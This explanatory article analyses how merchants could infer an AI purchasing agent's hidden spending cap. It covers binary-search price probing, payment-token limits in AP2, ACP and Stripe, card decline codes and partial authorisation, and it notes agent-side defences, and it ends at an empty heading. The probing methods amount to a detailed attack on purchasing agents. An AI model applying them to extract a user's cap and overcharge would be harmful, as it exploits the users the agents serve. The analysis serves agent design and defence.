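# How a merchant can infer an AI purchasing agent's spending cap from accepted and refused offers

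## The spending cap and what a refusal reveals

A purchasing agent is an AI system that finds, negotiates and pays for goods on a user's behalf, often while the user is away. The user describes what they want and sets a spending cap, the most the agent may pay in one transaction. The merchant does not know the cap, but it sees which offers the agent accepts or refuses, and each reply places the cap above or below the offered price. A merchant that can change its prices can therefore narrow the range where the cap could be, then charge close to the cap.

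Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. Google's assistant Gemini compares goods and checks out through Google Pay, and users can set "a hard spending cap upfront", according to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*. A Gemini purchase task specifies the item, budget, expiry date, delivery address and shops where the agent may buy, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet for the company's own agents, launched on 13 November 2026, with a security check for every purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents make purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

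People set caps because they do not fully trust the agent. Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for agent shopping in September 2026. The banks wrote that consumers worry agents "may buy the wrong thing or spend too much", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), which also reports that 24% of consumers are willing to let an agent both shop and pay. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Gemini uses for purchases, addresses similar concerns. Its designers list misread requests and "hallucinated" product details among the errors a payment system has to guard against. One of their sample instructions tells the agent to buy two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they become available, with the condition "don't spend more than $1000".

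The $1,000 cap in that instruction limits how much the user can lose. It doesn't estimate what two tickets are worth, and a user who could have had them for $300 would be annoyed to pay $1,000. A cap also doesn't approve everything beneath it. A consumer who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not the nonrefundable fare or the travel insurance that the agent picks within it. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* makes this point about record-keeping, and it applies equally to prices. Companies face the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that if a firm approves a renewal with a named supplier, an agent that takes a cheaper quote from someone else has exceeded its authority, even if it stays within the card limit.

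Users have reason to set the cap well above the price they expect, since its purpose is to prevent a disaster. The cap has to cover tax and delivery, prices can change between the instruction and the purchase, and a tight cap can make the purchase fail. Gemini's design probably gives them another reason, because a user cannot edit a purchase task and has to cancel it and create a new one. The gap between the expected price and the cap costs the user nothing as long as the merchant charges everyone the same price. A merchant that can find the cap could capture that gap by charging this user more.

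### The acceptance rule

The simplest purchasing agent accepts an offer if the product meets the request and the total price is at or below the cap, and otherwise refuses. The total must include tax, delivery and fees. If the cap applied only to the item price, a merchant could keep that price under the cap and charge the rest as shipping.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the same rule between two mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. The merchant checks a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The credential provider (the wallet, network or other body that releases the payment token) checks a Payment Mandate, which covers what the agent may pay. How much the payment side reveals to the merchant depends on the protocol's details, but even if it reveals nothing, the merchant can infer the cap from which offers the agent accepts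 and refuses.

Whether an agent has a hidden cap depends on when the user sees the price. With Google's agentic checkout, the user first confirms a total, and the agent buys only if the final price is the same or lower, according to Google's help page. The limit is the merchant's own quote, so the merchant has nothing to discover. AP2 has a similar mode, "Human Present", in which the user sees and approves the finished checkout. In its other mode, "Human Not Present", the user approves a set of constraints in advance and the agent assembles a purchase that satisfies them. The problem arises in this second mode, because the cap can be well above any price the merchant has quoted.

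A purchasing rule can require an agent to refuse any offer above its cap and to accept any suitable offer within it, but research prompts often state only the first requirement. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave buyer agents budgets meant to mirror "account balances or spending caps" and told them, "Only accept the deal if it's within budget". The buyer prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, likewise forbids accepting any price above the buyer's reservation price, which is the most the buyer will pay. Under either prompt, an agent can still turn down an affordable offer and hold out for a better one, and both prompts encourage this by making a lower price the goal. A satisficing agent instead accepts the first offer that meets its conditions, so its refusal of a suitable product can mean only that the price is above its cap.

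### One reply, one threshold query

Suppose a user asks for a particular model of coffee grinder and sets a cap of $183. The merchant's ordinary price is $140, including delivery and tax. The merchant believes the cap is a whole number of dollars from $100 to $227 and considers all 128 possibilities equally likely. This assumption favours the user, because real people presumably like round numbers, and an experienced merchant would start from a better guess.

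If the agent satisfices, the merchant could sell it the grinder for up to $183. Learning the cap is therefore worth up to $43 on this sale, about 31% of the ordinary price.

Now let the merchant quote $150. If the agent refuses, the cap is at most $149 and 50 possibilities remain. If it accepts, the cap is at least $150 and 78 remain. With a cap of $183 it accepts. The merchant next quotes $200, the agent refuses, and the 28 values from $200 to $227 drop out. The cap now lies between $150 and $199. Two replies have removed 78 of the 128 candidates, although the agent has not disclosed a single number. (A merchant that chose its prices with more care would do better than this.)

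Each of these offers is a threshold query, a question that reveals only whether a hidden number is at least a given value. Here the hidden number is the cap, c, and the given value is the price, p. If the merchant knows the cap is in the range from L to U, an acceptance raises L to p, and a refusal lowers U to p − 1. The merchant learns nothing from a price at or below L, or above U, because it already knows the reply.

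Computer scientists and economists have long studied this exchange as dynamic pricing. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026), the seller posts a series of prices, sees whether the buyer accepts each one, and adapts later prices to earlier replies. In *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), the seller observes only one bit, which is 1 if the buyer's hidden valuation is at least the posted price and 0 otherwise. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes the same binary feedback. Results from this literature apply to purchasing agents when the cap is treated as the valuation.

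An acceptance is clearer evidence than a refusal. If an agent accepts a grinder at $150, the grinder meets the request and the cap is at least $150. If it refuses at $200, it may have objected to something other than the price, such as the delivery date. The merchant can rule this out by changing only the price. If an agent that follows the simple rule accepts the grinder at $150 and then refuses it at $200 on otherwise identical terms, the price must be the reason.

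The example also assumes that an acceptance is not binding. After the agent indicates that it would pay $150, the merchant may still quote another price. If accepting at $150 completed the purchase, the search would end there, and the merchant would have to weigh each probe (an offer, cart or payment attempt made to learn the cap) against the sale.

### Cap, budget, working limit and willingness to pay

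A merchant that probes an agent does not necessarily find the spending cap, because other numbers can decide the reply.

One is the remaining budget, the unspent part of an allowance that covers several purchases. AP2's *Payment Mandate* separates it from the cap. An "amount range" constraint sets the most the agent may pay in a single payment, while a "budget" constraint limits the total of the requested amount and everything the agent has already spent under the mandate. Suppose the grinder's buyer also has a monthly allowance of $600, of which the agent has spent $450. The agent can now pay at most $150, so it refuses the grinder at $160 even though the cap is $183. The remaining budget also shrinks with every purchase, including those from other shops that this merchant doesn't know about.

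The working limit is the highest price the agent will accept in practice. For a satisficing agent with plenty of budget left, it equals the cap. It can be lower, for instance if the agent compares shops and will not pay more than $155 for a grinder that others sell for $150. A merchant can find the working limit by probing, but cannot tell from the replies whether the user would have allowed more. Agents' mistakes can also make the limit harder to infer. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found almost no errors when the newest models they tested had to pick a product within a stated budget, whereas Zhu and colleagues saw some buyer agents overspend in negotiation.

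Willingness to pay belongs to the user, not the agent, and is the highest price at which the user would still rather have the grinder than the money. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) calls it the seller's central unknown because it is the highest price at which a sale closes, and so the most the seller can charge. This is not quite right when an agent does the buying, because the sale then closes at any price up to the agent's working limit, regardless of the user's willingness to pay.

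The harm to the user from a higher price depends on what the purchase is worth to them, which may differ from their spending cap. *TERMS-Bench* scores a purchase as the buyer's reservation price minus the price paid, and scores no deal as zero. The same calculation can be done with the user's willingness to pay. If the grinder is worth $250 to the user, they gain $110 by buying at $140 and $67 by buying at $183. If it is worth $160, and the user set the cap at $183 only to make sure the purchase went through, they gain $20 at $140 but lose $23 at $183, and would have been better off not buying at the higher price. The merchant gains the same extra $43 in both cases. The benchmark cannot represent the second case because it uses one number for both the buyer's valuation and limit.

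An agent's messages can also reveal its spending limit. Alavi and Nozari recovered willingness to pay from dialogue alone, and *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains seller agents to infer hidden budgets from conversation. Even an agent that only accepts or refuses offers reveals its limit.

### What a search needs

A search for the cap works only under certain conditions, and each of them gives the buyer's side somewhere to intervene.

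To narrow down the cap, the merchant must be able to vary the price it quotes to the agent. A shop with one public price of $140 learns only whether the cap is at least $140. Individual quotes, coupons and delivery charges let it test other prices. An agent can make this testing unprofitable by refusing offers within its cap, because the merchant then earns nothing from the raised prices. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) describes an extreme version, in which a buyer who knows that the seller is running a search refuses early prices it would be willing to pay, which quickly drives later prices down.

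The merchant also has to see the agent's replies and be able to tell that they are about price. The agent can make this harder by not giving a reason when it refuses, since a bare "no" could be about the price, the product or the delivery date.

The cap must stay fixed during the search, or earlier replies no longer help the merchant locate it. In current products it mostly does. A Gemini user cannot edit the budget of a live task, and although AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, software can exchange many offers in that time. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* covers the opposite case, in which the buyer's valuation is drawn anew each round, so the seller can learn how valuations are distributed but cannot narrow down any single one. A merchant that cannot link two visits is in a similar position, because it cannot tell whether the same cap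 applies to both.

Finally, the agent has to keep answering. A human shopper who heard five prices for one grinder in a minute would probably leave, but a software agent will keep responding unless it is designed to stop. Zhu and colleagues let their negotiations run for up to 30 rounds. A limit on attempts ends the exchange before the merchant has tested enough prices to infer the cap.

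## What payment tokens, quotes and declines tell the merchant

A merchant does not need to search for the cap if the payment system reveals it. Several systems attach a maximum amount to the payment credential to prevent overcharging, and in some of them the merchant can read that maximum. If an agent enters the user's spending cap there, the merchant learns the exact cap from a single purchase. An agent can also reveal the cap before any payment, for instance by searching a shop's catalogue for grinders "under $183".

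### The maximum amount in a payment token

Stripe, a payment processor, lets agents pay with shared payment tokens. A token is a limited reference to a payment method in the agent's Stripe account, and a seller can charge the card through it without seeing the card number. The seller can also retrieve the token's details. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, these include the most the seller can charge (`usage_limits.max_amount`), the expiry time and the amount charged so far.

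Whether a payment token reveals the agent's spending cap depends on the maximum the agent enters. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* has the agent set this maximum "to match the total amount of the transaction". For a grinder quoted at $150, the agent enters $150, which the seller already knows.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) has the same field. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created ACP as an open standard for purchases by agents, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Each ACP payment carries an "allowance" that ties it to one merchant and one checkout session and sets an expiry time and a `max_amount`. In OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the example value for `max_amount` is "checkout_total", so OpenAI evidently means the cart total too. But the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* defines the field only as the maximum charge, and a developer working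 from it could reasonably enter the user's cap. The mistake would pass a format check, because both numbers are valid amounts.

Only some merchants see the allowance itself. OpenAI sends it to the merchant's payment processor, receives a token in return and forwards the token to the merchant. But large merchants that store card data themselves can take the processor's place and receive the allowance directly.

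A maximum slightly above the cart total can also reveal the cap. Suppose an agent allows 10% extra in case tax or delivery changes, but never exceeds the cap. For a $150 cart it authorises $165, and a merchant that knows the rule learns that the cap is at least $165. For a $170 cart, 10% extra would make the maximum $187, but the agent authorises only $183. The merchant sees that the margin is below 10% and infers that the cap is $183. Authorising only the cart total avoids this, although a late change in the price then requires a new token.

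Even a token for exactly the cart total, say $150, shows that the agent was willing to pay that much, whether or not the seller ever charges it. In Stripe's sample, the token lasts 24 hours. A seller could leave it unused and quote a higher price, having learned something about the cap without completing a sale. An agent can watch for this pattern, and Stripe lets it revoke a token at any time.

ACP's best-known use, checkout inside ChatGPT, is gone, but the standard is still used as payment infrastructure, according to Lumar's *ACP*, which the company last checked on 17 November 2026. The choice between cart total and cap still applies to any system that uses this kind of token.

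### Where AP2 keeps the cap

A cart total can serve as the limit only if the user approves the finished cart. When the user is away, the cap has to be written down beforehand, and version 0.2 of AP2 puts it in the Payment Mandate. With the grinder and its $183 cap, a purchase in the user's absence goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, "open" meaning that they are not yet tied to a particular cart. The open Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable items and merchants. The open Payment Mandate holds the $183 cap in a constraint called `payment.amount_range`, and any total allowance in another called `payment.budget`.
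2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by conventional software instead of an AI model, shows the mandates to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs them, and the user leaves.
3. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant. The merchant returns a signed checkout with a total of, say, $150, and asks for a mandate.
4. The agent writes a closed version of each mandate for this checkout and signs both with its own key. The closed Payment Mandate gives the exact amount, $150.
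5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider. The credential provider checks that $150 is within the permitted range and creates a payment token, sometimes with the card network's help.
6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the cart against the user's constraints and starts the payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant then each issue a signed receipt.

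AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints, one on merchants and one on the items in the cart. Neither includes an amount, so the merchant's own check does not involve the cap. If every party keeps to its role and the merchant cannot read the token, the merchant has to probe with offers to find the cap.

The Checkout Mandate can still help a merchant plan a search. AP2's sample mandate expires one hour after its creation, so a merchant that received it would know how long the user's instructions remained valid. The list of allowed merchants may also show how much competition there is, because the agent conceals the other shops' names but not the number of entries. A merchant that is alone on the list knows that the agent cannot buy elsewhere under that mandate. AP2 allows the trusted surface to add decoy entries, which would hide the real number of allowed merchants.

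Developers could also put the cap back into the merchant's document. AP2's introduction describes the user's Checkout Mandate as containing "the list of conditions" for the purchase, and its concert-ticket example includes a price limit. The detailed specification keeps amounts in the Payment Mandate but lets developers define new constraints for either mandate. A developer who followed the introduction by adding a price limit to the Checkout Mandate would disclose the cap, because the merchant has to evaluate every constraint it receives.

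The first version of AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, separated the two sides less clearly. A user who would be away signed an Intent Mandate, which stated the purchase conditions and included the agent's plain-language restatement of the request. Agents shared this mandate with merchants, who used it to judge whether they could fill the order. If the user had said "don't spend more than $183", the merchant could read the cap in that restatement.

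### When the merchant does its own processing

The separation in version 0.2 depends on different organisations holding each role, but AP2 allows one company to hold several. Its examples include a merchant that is its own payment processor. Such a merchant receives the payment token in both roles, so what it can learn depends partly on what the token contains.

AP2 requires the processor to verify that the token is for this checkout, and suggests placing the closed Payment Mandate inside the token as one way to do this. The closed mandate would not reveal the cap, because it contains only the price the merchant set. But in AP2's example of a purchase without the user, the token carries Payment Mandates in the plural, and the processor also checks a link to the open Checkout Mandate. That link is in the open Payment Mandate, alongside the cap, so the token may contain the cap too.

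AP2 mandates use a signed format called SD-JWT, which lets the agent reveal some parts of a document and conceal others. The signature proves who approved the contents but does not encrypt them, so anyone who holds a revealed part can read it. In AP2's sample Payment Mandate, the agent can conceal the names of individual merchants, but the amount range is in the same revealed block as the link to the Checkout Mandate. A processor that checks the link also sees the maximum, which in the sample is $200 for a purchase of $199.

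AP2's privacy rule does not solve this by itself. Under the rule, agents reveal only what a verifier needs, but the credential provider needs the cap to check the amount. The processor could do its job without the cap if the credential provider put only the closed mandate in the token, or if the agent could reveal the link separately.

A merchant that uses an outside processor still receives the token. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the shopping steps around an AP2 payment, the agent's platform sends the token to the merchant, which forwards it to the processor. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* places the Payment Mandate in this token without specifying whether the merchant can read it. Its example labels the token "PAYMENT_GATEWAY", which in Google Pay means a token encrypted so that the processor can open it but the merchant can't. That kind of encryption would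 hide the cap from a merchant that uses an outside processor, but not from one that does its own processing, because it would hold the key.

A merchant can also be the credential provider, for example if it stores its customers' cards. The agent then sends it the open Payment Mandate directly, and the merchant needs the cap to do the credential provider's check. AP2 also notes that parties could share mandates under separate agreements outside the protocol. A processor could therefore pass caps to merchants by contract.

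In all of these cases, the merchant learns the cap only after it has signed a checkout with a fixed total. It cannot then raise the price of that purchase, because the closed mandates are tied to the checkout. The merchant can use the cap if the purchase falls through and the agent returns for a new quote, or if the mandate covers repeat purchases. It could also start from that cap when estimating the same user's limit on a later visit.

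### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google designed Verifiable Intent to work alongside AP2. Fourez (2026) introduced it for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, from which each party receives only the information it needs.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which describes a draft version, 0.1, divides the record into three layers. The first is a credential that identifies the user and lasts about a year. In the second, the user signs the limits on the agent's purchases, including the cap. The agent creates the third when it buys something, and splits it into a checkout document for the merchant, which contains the final cart, and a payment document for the card network, which contains the final payment amount.

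The division is much like AP2's, with the cap on the payment side. Mastercard addresses the payment document to the network, whereas AP2 puts the Payment Mandates in a token that the merchant receives. Mastercard's approach could make the merchant less likely to see the cap, but the draft does not specify how the documents are sent, and a company could still route the payment document through the merchant. The second layer also contains the user's limits for both checkout and payment, so the agent has to conceal the payment part whenever it shows that layer to a merchant.

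When the agent acts alone, the limits in the second layer last from 24 hours to 30 days in Mastercard's design, while AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task. If the limits last 30 days, a merchant that has to search for the cap could spread its probes over several weeks and make them look like ordinary price changes.

### Quotes and abandoned carts

If no document reveals the cap, the merchant has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent can create, update, retrieve, complete or cancel a checkout session, and the merchant responds to each request with the current cart, including the total. The merchant therefore needs no special message to quote a price, and it makes a new offer whenever it returns a different total.

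The agent accepts an offer by completing the session with a payment token. None of the five requests lets it say that it would pay a given price without buying, so an acceptance, unlike the non-binding ones in the earlier example, normally completes the sale and ends the merchant's search for the cap. After a refusal, the merchant can continue the search if the agent comes back for another quote.

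An agent can refuse by cancelling the session or by doing nothing. In Adyen's version of the checkout, cancelling is optional and releases any stock the merchant has reserved. If the agent does nothing, the merchant sees an unfinished cart. A UCP checkout expires after six hours unless the merchant sets another time, and a cart that was ready for payment stays in that state.

An abandoned cart is weaker evidence of the agent's spending cap than an explicit refusal, because the agent may have found the grinder elsewhere or its software may have crashed. The merchant also has to decide how long to wait before counting silence as a refusal. An agent that cancels promptly frees the stock for other customers, but it also speeds up any search for its cap by giving the merchant an answer sooner.

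Changes to a cart can reveal more than a refusal. Suppose the merchant offers the grinder for $172 with $18 express delivery, a total of $190. The agent switches to standard delivery for $9 and completes the purchase at $181. If it switched only because $190 was above its cap, the cap is between $181 and $189, which reduces the 128 possibilities to nine. The agent can prevent this inference by choosing delivery according to a fixed rule, such as the cheapest option that arrives by Friday, regardless of the total. The merchant then learns only that the cap is at least $181.

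### Failed mandate checks

An agent that works properly refuses a price above its cap before it attempts to pay. AI models make mistakes, so AP2 suggests having conventional software check each closed mandate before the agent signs it. If a payment above the cap gets past that check, the credential provider should refuse to release a token.

The credential provider sends its error to the agent, and AP2 does not require it to notify the merchant. The merchant never receives a token, which looks the same as an abandoned cart. It can suspect that the price was too high, but it has no confirmation.

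AP2 defines four error codes:

- `invalid_credential` means that the mandate failed verification, for example because of a bad signature.
- `invalid_mandate` means that the mandate does not approve the requested action.
- `unresolved_constraint` means that the mandate contains an unknown constraint, or that the verifier could not confirm that the purchase meets the constraints.
- `mandates_not_supported` means that the verifier does not accept mandates for this action.

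A payment above the cap could produce either `invalid_mandate` or `unresolved_constraint`, since their definitions overlap. Neither code includes an amount. The agent always receives the code, from the merchant if the problem is with the Checkout Mandate, and from the credential provider or the network if it is with the Payment Mandate. The payment processor sends its own receipt to the agent, the credential provider and possibly the network. AP2 does not list the merchant among the recipients, although the merchant will find out from its processor whether a payment went through.

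The codes may be less risky than the explanation that can accompany them. An AP2 receipt has an optional field for a plain-language description, and a helpful developer might write "amount exceeds the $183 limit". That text goes to the agent, which may be talking to the merchant at the time and could repeat it. A credential provider can avoid this by leaving the number out.

An `unresolved_constraint` error can also bring the user back to approve the finished checkout. The user then sees the price before paying and can reject $183 for a grinder that normally costs $140. AP2 lets merchants request this confirmation, but a merchant hoping to charge close to the cap has little reason to request it.

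UCP adds seven more error codes for AP2 purchases. They cover problems such as missing or expired mandates and invalid signatures, and none concerns the amount.

### Card declines

When a card is declined, the issuer sends its response through the card network to the merchant's processor, which passes it to the merchant. If the issuer enforces the spending cap, the merchant can therefore receive the reason the payment failed, which under AP2 would have gone to the agent.

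This can happen when a company gives its agent a virtual card with a limit on each purchase and no separate cap in the agent's instructions. With a $183 limit on the card, the agent might accept a $200 cart, only for the issuer to reject the payment. The response usually contains one of the standard two-digit codes:

- Code 51 means insufficient funds. The payment is more than the money or credit available.
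- Code 61 means that the payment exceeds an amount limit on the card. Depending on the card, this may be a limit for one purchase or for a period such as a day.
- Code 05, "do not honour", is a generic decline. Issuers use it for many reasons, including suspected fraud.

Code 61 is the most informative of these because, unlike an agent's refusal, it shows that the amount was the problem. If the limit applies to each purchase, the merchant now knows it is below $200 and could narrow the range with further attempts. If the limit is daily, approval also depends on what the agent has already spent that day.

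A code 51 decline reflects only the remaining budget, but the merchant can mistake it for evidence of the spending cap. If the monthly allowance from the earlier example is on a prepaid card with $150 left, a $160 payment fails, and the merchant might wrongly conclude that the cap is below $160.

A merchant who receives a generic decline can't tell whether the amount mattered. Issuers can therefore protect agents by using generic codes, but this makes it harder for honest merchants to know whether to try again.

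Before a seller attempts a payment, Stripe's token may also include an estimate of how likely the issuer is to decline it and a recommendation to block or continue, according to Stripe. The estimate concerns the card and the transaction, and a high score could have causes unrelated to the amount, so it doesn't provide a threshold the way a decline with code 61 does.

### Partial authorisation

Some card issuers can approve part of a payment instead of declining it, which is called partial authorisation. It exists for cases such as a shopper with $40 left on a prepaid card who wants to buy $55 of groceries. The issuer approves $40, and the shopper pays the other $15 in cash.

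A partial approval can reveal an agent's spending cap. Suppose the user sets the cap by loading a prepaid card with exactly $183, and the merchant requests $200. If the issuer approves $183 instead of declining, that one response identifies the cap from the 128 amounts the merchant had considered possible.

Several things have to be in place for this to work. The merchant must indicate in its request that it can accept a partial approval, and the issuer and the card must support it. Support is most common on prepaid and debit cards. Many online shops have no way to collect the rest of the price by another method, so they would have to reverse the partial approval and release the money. A merchant can tell in advance whether a card is a likely candidate, since Stripe's token shows whether it is credit, debit or prepaid. (The token also shows a card fingerprint, which matters for linking separate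 visits.)

The number is the amount available on the card, which equals the cap only if the user or issuer has set the card up that way. If the card were a debit card linked to a current account with $2,400 in it, the bank would approve the $200 payment. If the agent has already spent some of a prepaid balance, the number is the remaining budget.

Payment tokens issued for the exact cart total prevent most attempts to find an agent's cap by requesting larger payments. If the agent has accepted a $150 cart and issued a $150 token, the merchant cannot use the token to request $200. A partial approval could reveal only an available balance below $150, and the agent's acceptance has already shown that its cap is at least $150. The risk is greater when an agent types a card number into an ordinary web checkout, because the card number doesn't limit the merchant to the agreed total. A merchant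 that requested more would be overcharging, and the user would have a record to support a dispute.

The simplest precaution for users of prepaid cards is to keep the balance different from the cap and let the agent's software enforce the cap. Issuers of cards for agents could also turn off partial authorisation, so that the merchant receives an ordinary decline.

### The channels compared

The last column shows whether a merchant would still have to try several prices to find the cap.

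| Channel | What the merchant sees | Is a search needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment token limited to the cart total | Its own price, and the fact that the agent accepted it | Yes |
| Payment token limited to the user's cap | The cap | No |
| AP2 Checkout Mandate | Permitted items and merchants, but no amount | Yes |
| AP2 open Payment Mandate, if the merchant can read it as processor or credential provider | The cap, and any total allowance | No |
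| Verifiable Intent checkout document | The final cart, without the user's payment limits | Yes |
| Completed purchase | The agent would pay at least this price | Yes, but the sale usually ends it |
| Cancelled or abandoned cart | No purchase, and usually no reason | Yes |
| Failed check at the credential provider | No token arrives | Yes |
| Card decline, code 51 | The payment exceeds the available funds | Yes, and it may find the balance instead of the cap |
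| Card decline, code 61 | The payment exceeds a limit on the card | Yes |
| Generic card decline | The payment failed, without a clear reason | Yes |
| Partial authorisation | The amount available on the card | No, if that amount equals the cap |

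## Binary search and the number of offers it takes

If the payment system hides the cap from the merchant, the merchant has to find it by quoting prices. Designers of purchasing agents need to know how many offers that takes, because an agent that answers that many reveals its cap. The search is easiest when the merchant loses nothing by asking and the agent always replies truthfully and keeps replying after each acceptance or refusal. In a real checkout, accepting an offer normally completes the sale, but the easiest case shows how quickly a merchant can find the cap.

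### Seven offers for a $183 cap

The standard method is binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range each time:

1. Start with the lowest and highest values the cap could have, L and U.
2. Quote a price p that splits the candidates in half, with as many below p as at or above it.
3. If the agent accepts, raise L to p. If it refuses, lower U to p − 1.
4. Repeat until L and U are equal.

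For the coffee grinder, the merchant starts with 128 candidates, from $100 to $227. The agent's cap is $183.

| Offer | Price | Reply | Cap is now between | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $164 | Accepts | $164 and $227 | 64 |
| 2 | $196 | Refuses | $164 and $195 | 32 |
| 3 | $180 | Accepts | $180 and $195 | 16 |
| 4 | $188 | Refuses | $180 and $187 | 8 |
| 5 | $184 | Refuses | $180 and $183 | 4 |
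| 6 | $182 | Accepts | $182 and $183 | 2 |
| 7 | $183 | Accepts | $183 | 1 |

The merchant's earlier offers of $150 and $200 left 50 possible caps, while two offers chosen by binary search leave 32. A merchant that started at the ordinary price of $140 and raised it by a dollar each time would need 45 offers, ending with the refusal at $184.

With 1 for each acceptance and 0 for each refusal, the seven replies become 1010011, which is 83 in binary. Adding $83 to the lowest candidate, $100, gives the cap of $183. In effect, the agent has sent the merchant its cap one binary digit at a time. Bruno, De Prisco and Vaccaro (2025), in *Old and New Results on Alphabetic Codes*, describe the general rule. Any search that uses only threshold queries gives each candidate its own string of 0s and 1s, and the alphabetical order of the strings matches the order of the candidates. Conversely, any code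 with this property can serve as a search plan.

### Why seven is the minimum

If the merchant makes n offers and each reply is a yes or a no, there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of replies. The merchant can base each price only on earlier replies, so if two caps produce the same sequence, it quotes the same prices to both and cannot tell them apart. To identify any one of N caps, it therefore needs a different sequence for each, so 2ⁿ must be at least N. The smallest such n is log₂ N, rounded up. For 128 caps, that is seven, since 2⁷ = 128.

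A lucky merchant can finish sooner. If it offered $183 and then $184, an acceptance followed by a refusal would show that the cap is $183. But if the agent refuses $183, 83 candidates remain, which can take seven more offers, so the worst case rises to eight. When all 128 caps are equally likely, no plan averages fewer than seven offers. *Learning in repeated auctions* likewise gives binary search as the method with the fewest queries when the hidden value is fixed, although it is costly if every refusal loses a sale.

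Making the cap more precise does little to slow the search, because each doubling of the number of possible caps adds only one offer. If the cap could be any amount from $100.00 to $227.99, there are 12,800 possibilities. Thirteen replies can distinguish only 8,192 of them, so the merchant needs 14 offers, fewer than half of the 30 rounds that Zhu and colleagues allowed their negotiating agents. A cap to the cent anywhere up to $10,000 would take 20 offers.

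Ruling out part of the range in advance saves the merchant few offers. A merchant that already knows the agent will pay the ordinary price of $140 can eliminate 40 of the 128 candidates, but searching the remaining 88 still takes up to seven offers, and about 6.5 on average.

### What the merchant already knows

Prior knowledge helps much more if it singles out a few likely caps. Say the merchant is sure that the cap is one of four amounts, with these probabilities:

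- $100: 1/8
- $150: 1/4
- $175: 1/8
- $200: 1/2

Binary search always finds the cap in two offers. A merchant that uses the probabilities can do slightly better on average by testing $200 first. Half the time the agent accepts, which ends the search. If the agent refuses, the merchant quotes $150. A second refusal means the cap is $100. If the agent accepts, the cap is $150 or $175, and a third offer determines which.

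No series of yes-or-no questions can identify the cap in fewer questions, on average, than the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible caps, weighted by p, the probability of each cap. Here the logarithms are 3, 2, 3 and 1, so the entropy is 1.75 bits.

This follows from a version of the counting argument. A cap that the merchant identifies after one reply uses up half of all possible reply sequences, one that takes two replies uses up a quarter, and so on. These shares can't add up to more than one, so the merchant can identify only a limited number of caps quickly, and does best if those are the most likely ones.

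With these four caps, the plan that opens at $200 averages 1.875 offers, a little above the entropy, and no search with prices does better. Opening at $175 averages 2 offers, and opening at $150 averages 2.25. One can check this with a method that Edgar Gilbert and Edward Moore devised for ordered codes, which Bruno and colleagues describe in their survey. The method finds the best plan for every pair of neighbouring candidates, then for every group of three, and builds up to the full list.

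A Huffman code, the standard way to give the shortest codewords to the most common symbols, would take an average of 1.75 questions. The table compares the number of questions each method takes.

| Cap | Probability | Binary search | Best search with prices | Huffman code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $150 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| $175 | 1/8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $200 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
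| Average | | 2 | 1.875 | 1.75 |

The merchant can't use the Huffman code because its second question, asked after $200 is ruled out, would have to separate $150 from both $100 and $175. No price does that, since an agent with a cap of $175 accepts every offer that an agent with a cap of $150 accepts. A price can only separate lower caps from higher ones, so the merchant should use an ordered search tree, in which every question splits the caps that way.

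A price can only separate higher caps from lower ones, which rules out most yes-or-no questions. Excluding duplicates and questions with a known answer, there are seven ways to divide four caps into two groups, and prices can make only three of them. The gap widens quickly as the number of possible caps grows. For n caps, prices can make only n − 1 divisions, whereas a Huffman strategy may draw on all 2ⁿ possible questions, as Filmus and Mehalel (2021) note in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*.

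Even so, being limited to price offers never adds many questions. Bruno, De Prisco and colleagues (2024), in *Bounds and Algorithms for Alphabetic Codes and Binary Search Trees*, cite Gilbert and Moore's result that the best ordered search averages less than the entropy plus two questions. A Huffman code averages less than the entropy plus one. The difference is clear when the merchant is nearly certain of the cap. Suppose it believes that the cap is $200 with probability 98%, and $150 or $250 with probability 1% each. The entropy is only 0.16 bits, but the best search with prices averages 1.99 offers, against 1.02 questions for the Huffman code, because the merchant needs both an acceptance at $200 and a refusal at $250 to confirm a cap of $200.

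The difficulty would disappear if the merchant could also ask questions like "is the cap exactly $200?" In *Twenty (simple) questions*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) proved that a searcher who can ask both these and threshold questions needs, on average, at most one more question than the entropy. An agent that only accepts or refuses prices doesn't answer questions about the exact cap, but one that chats with the merchant might.

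### Do people set round-number caps?

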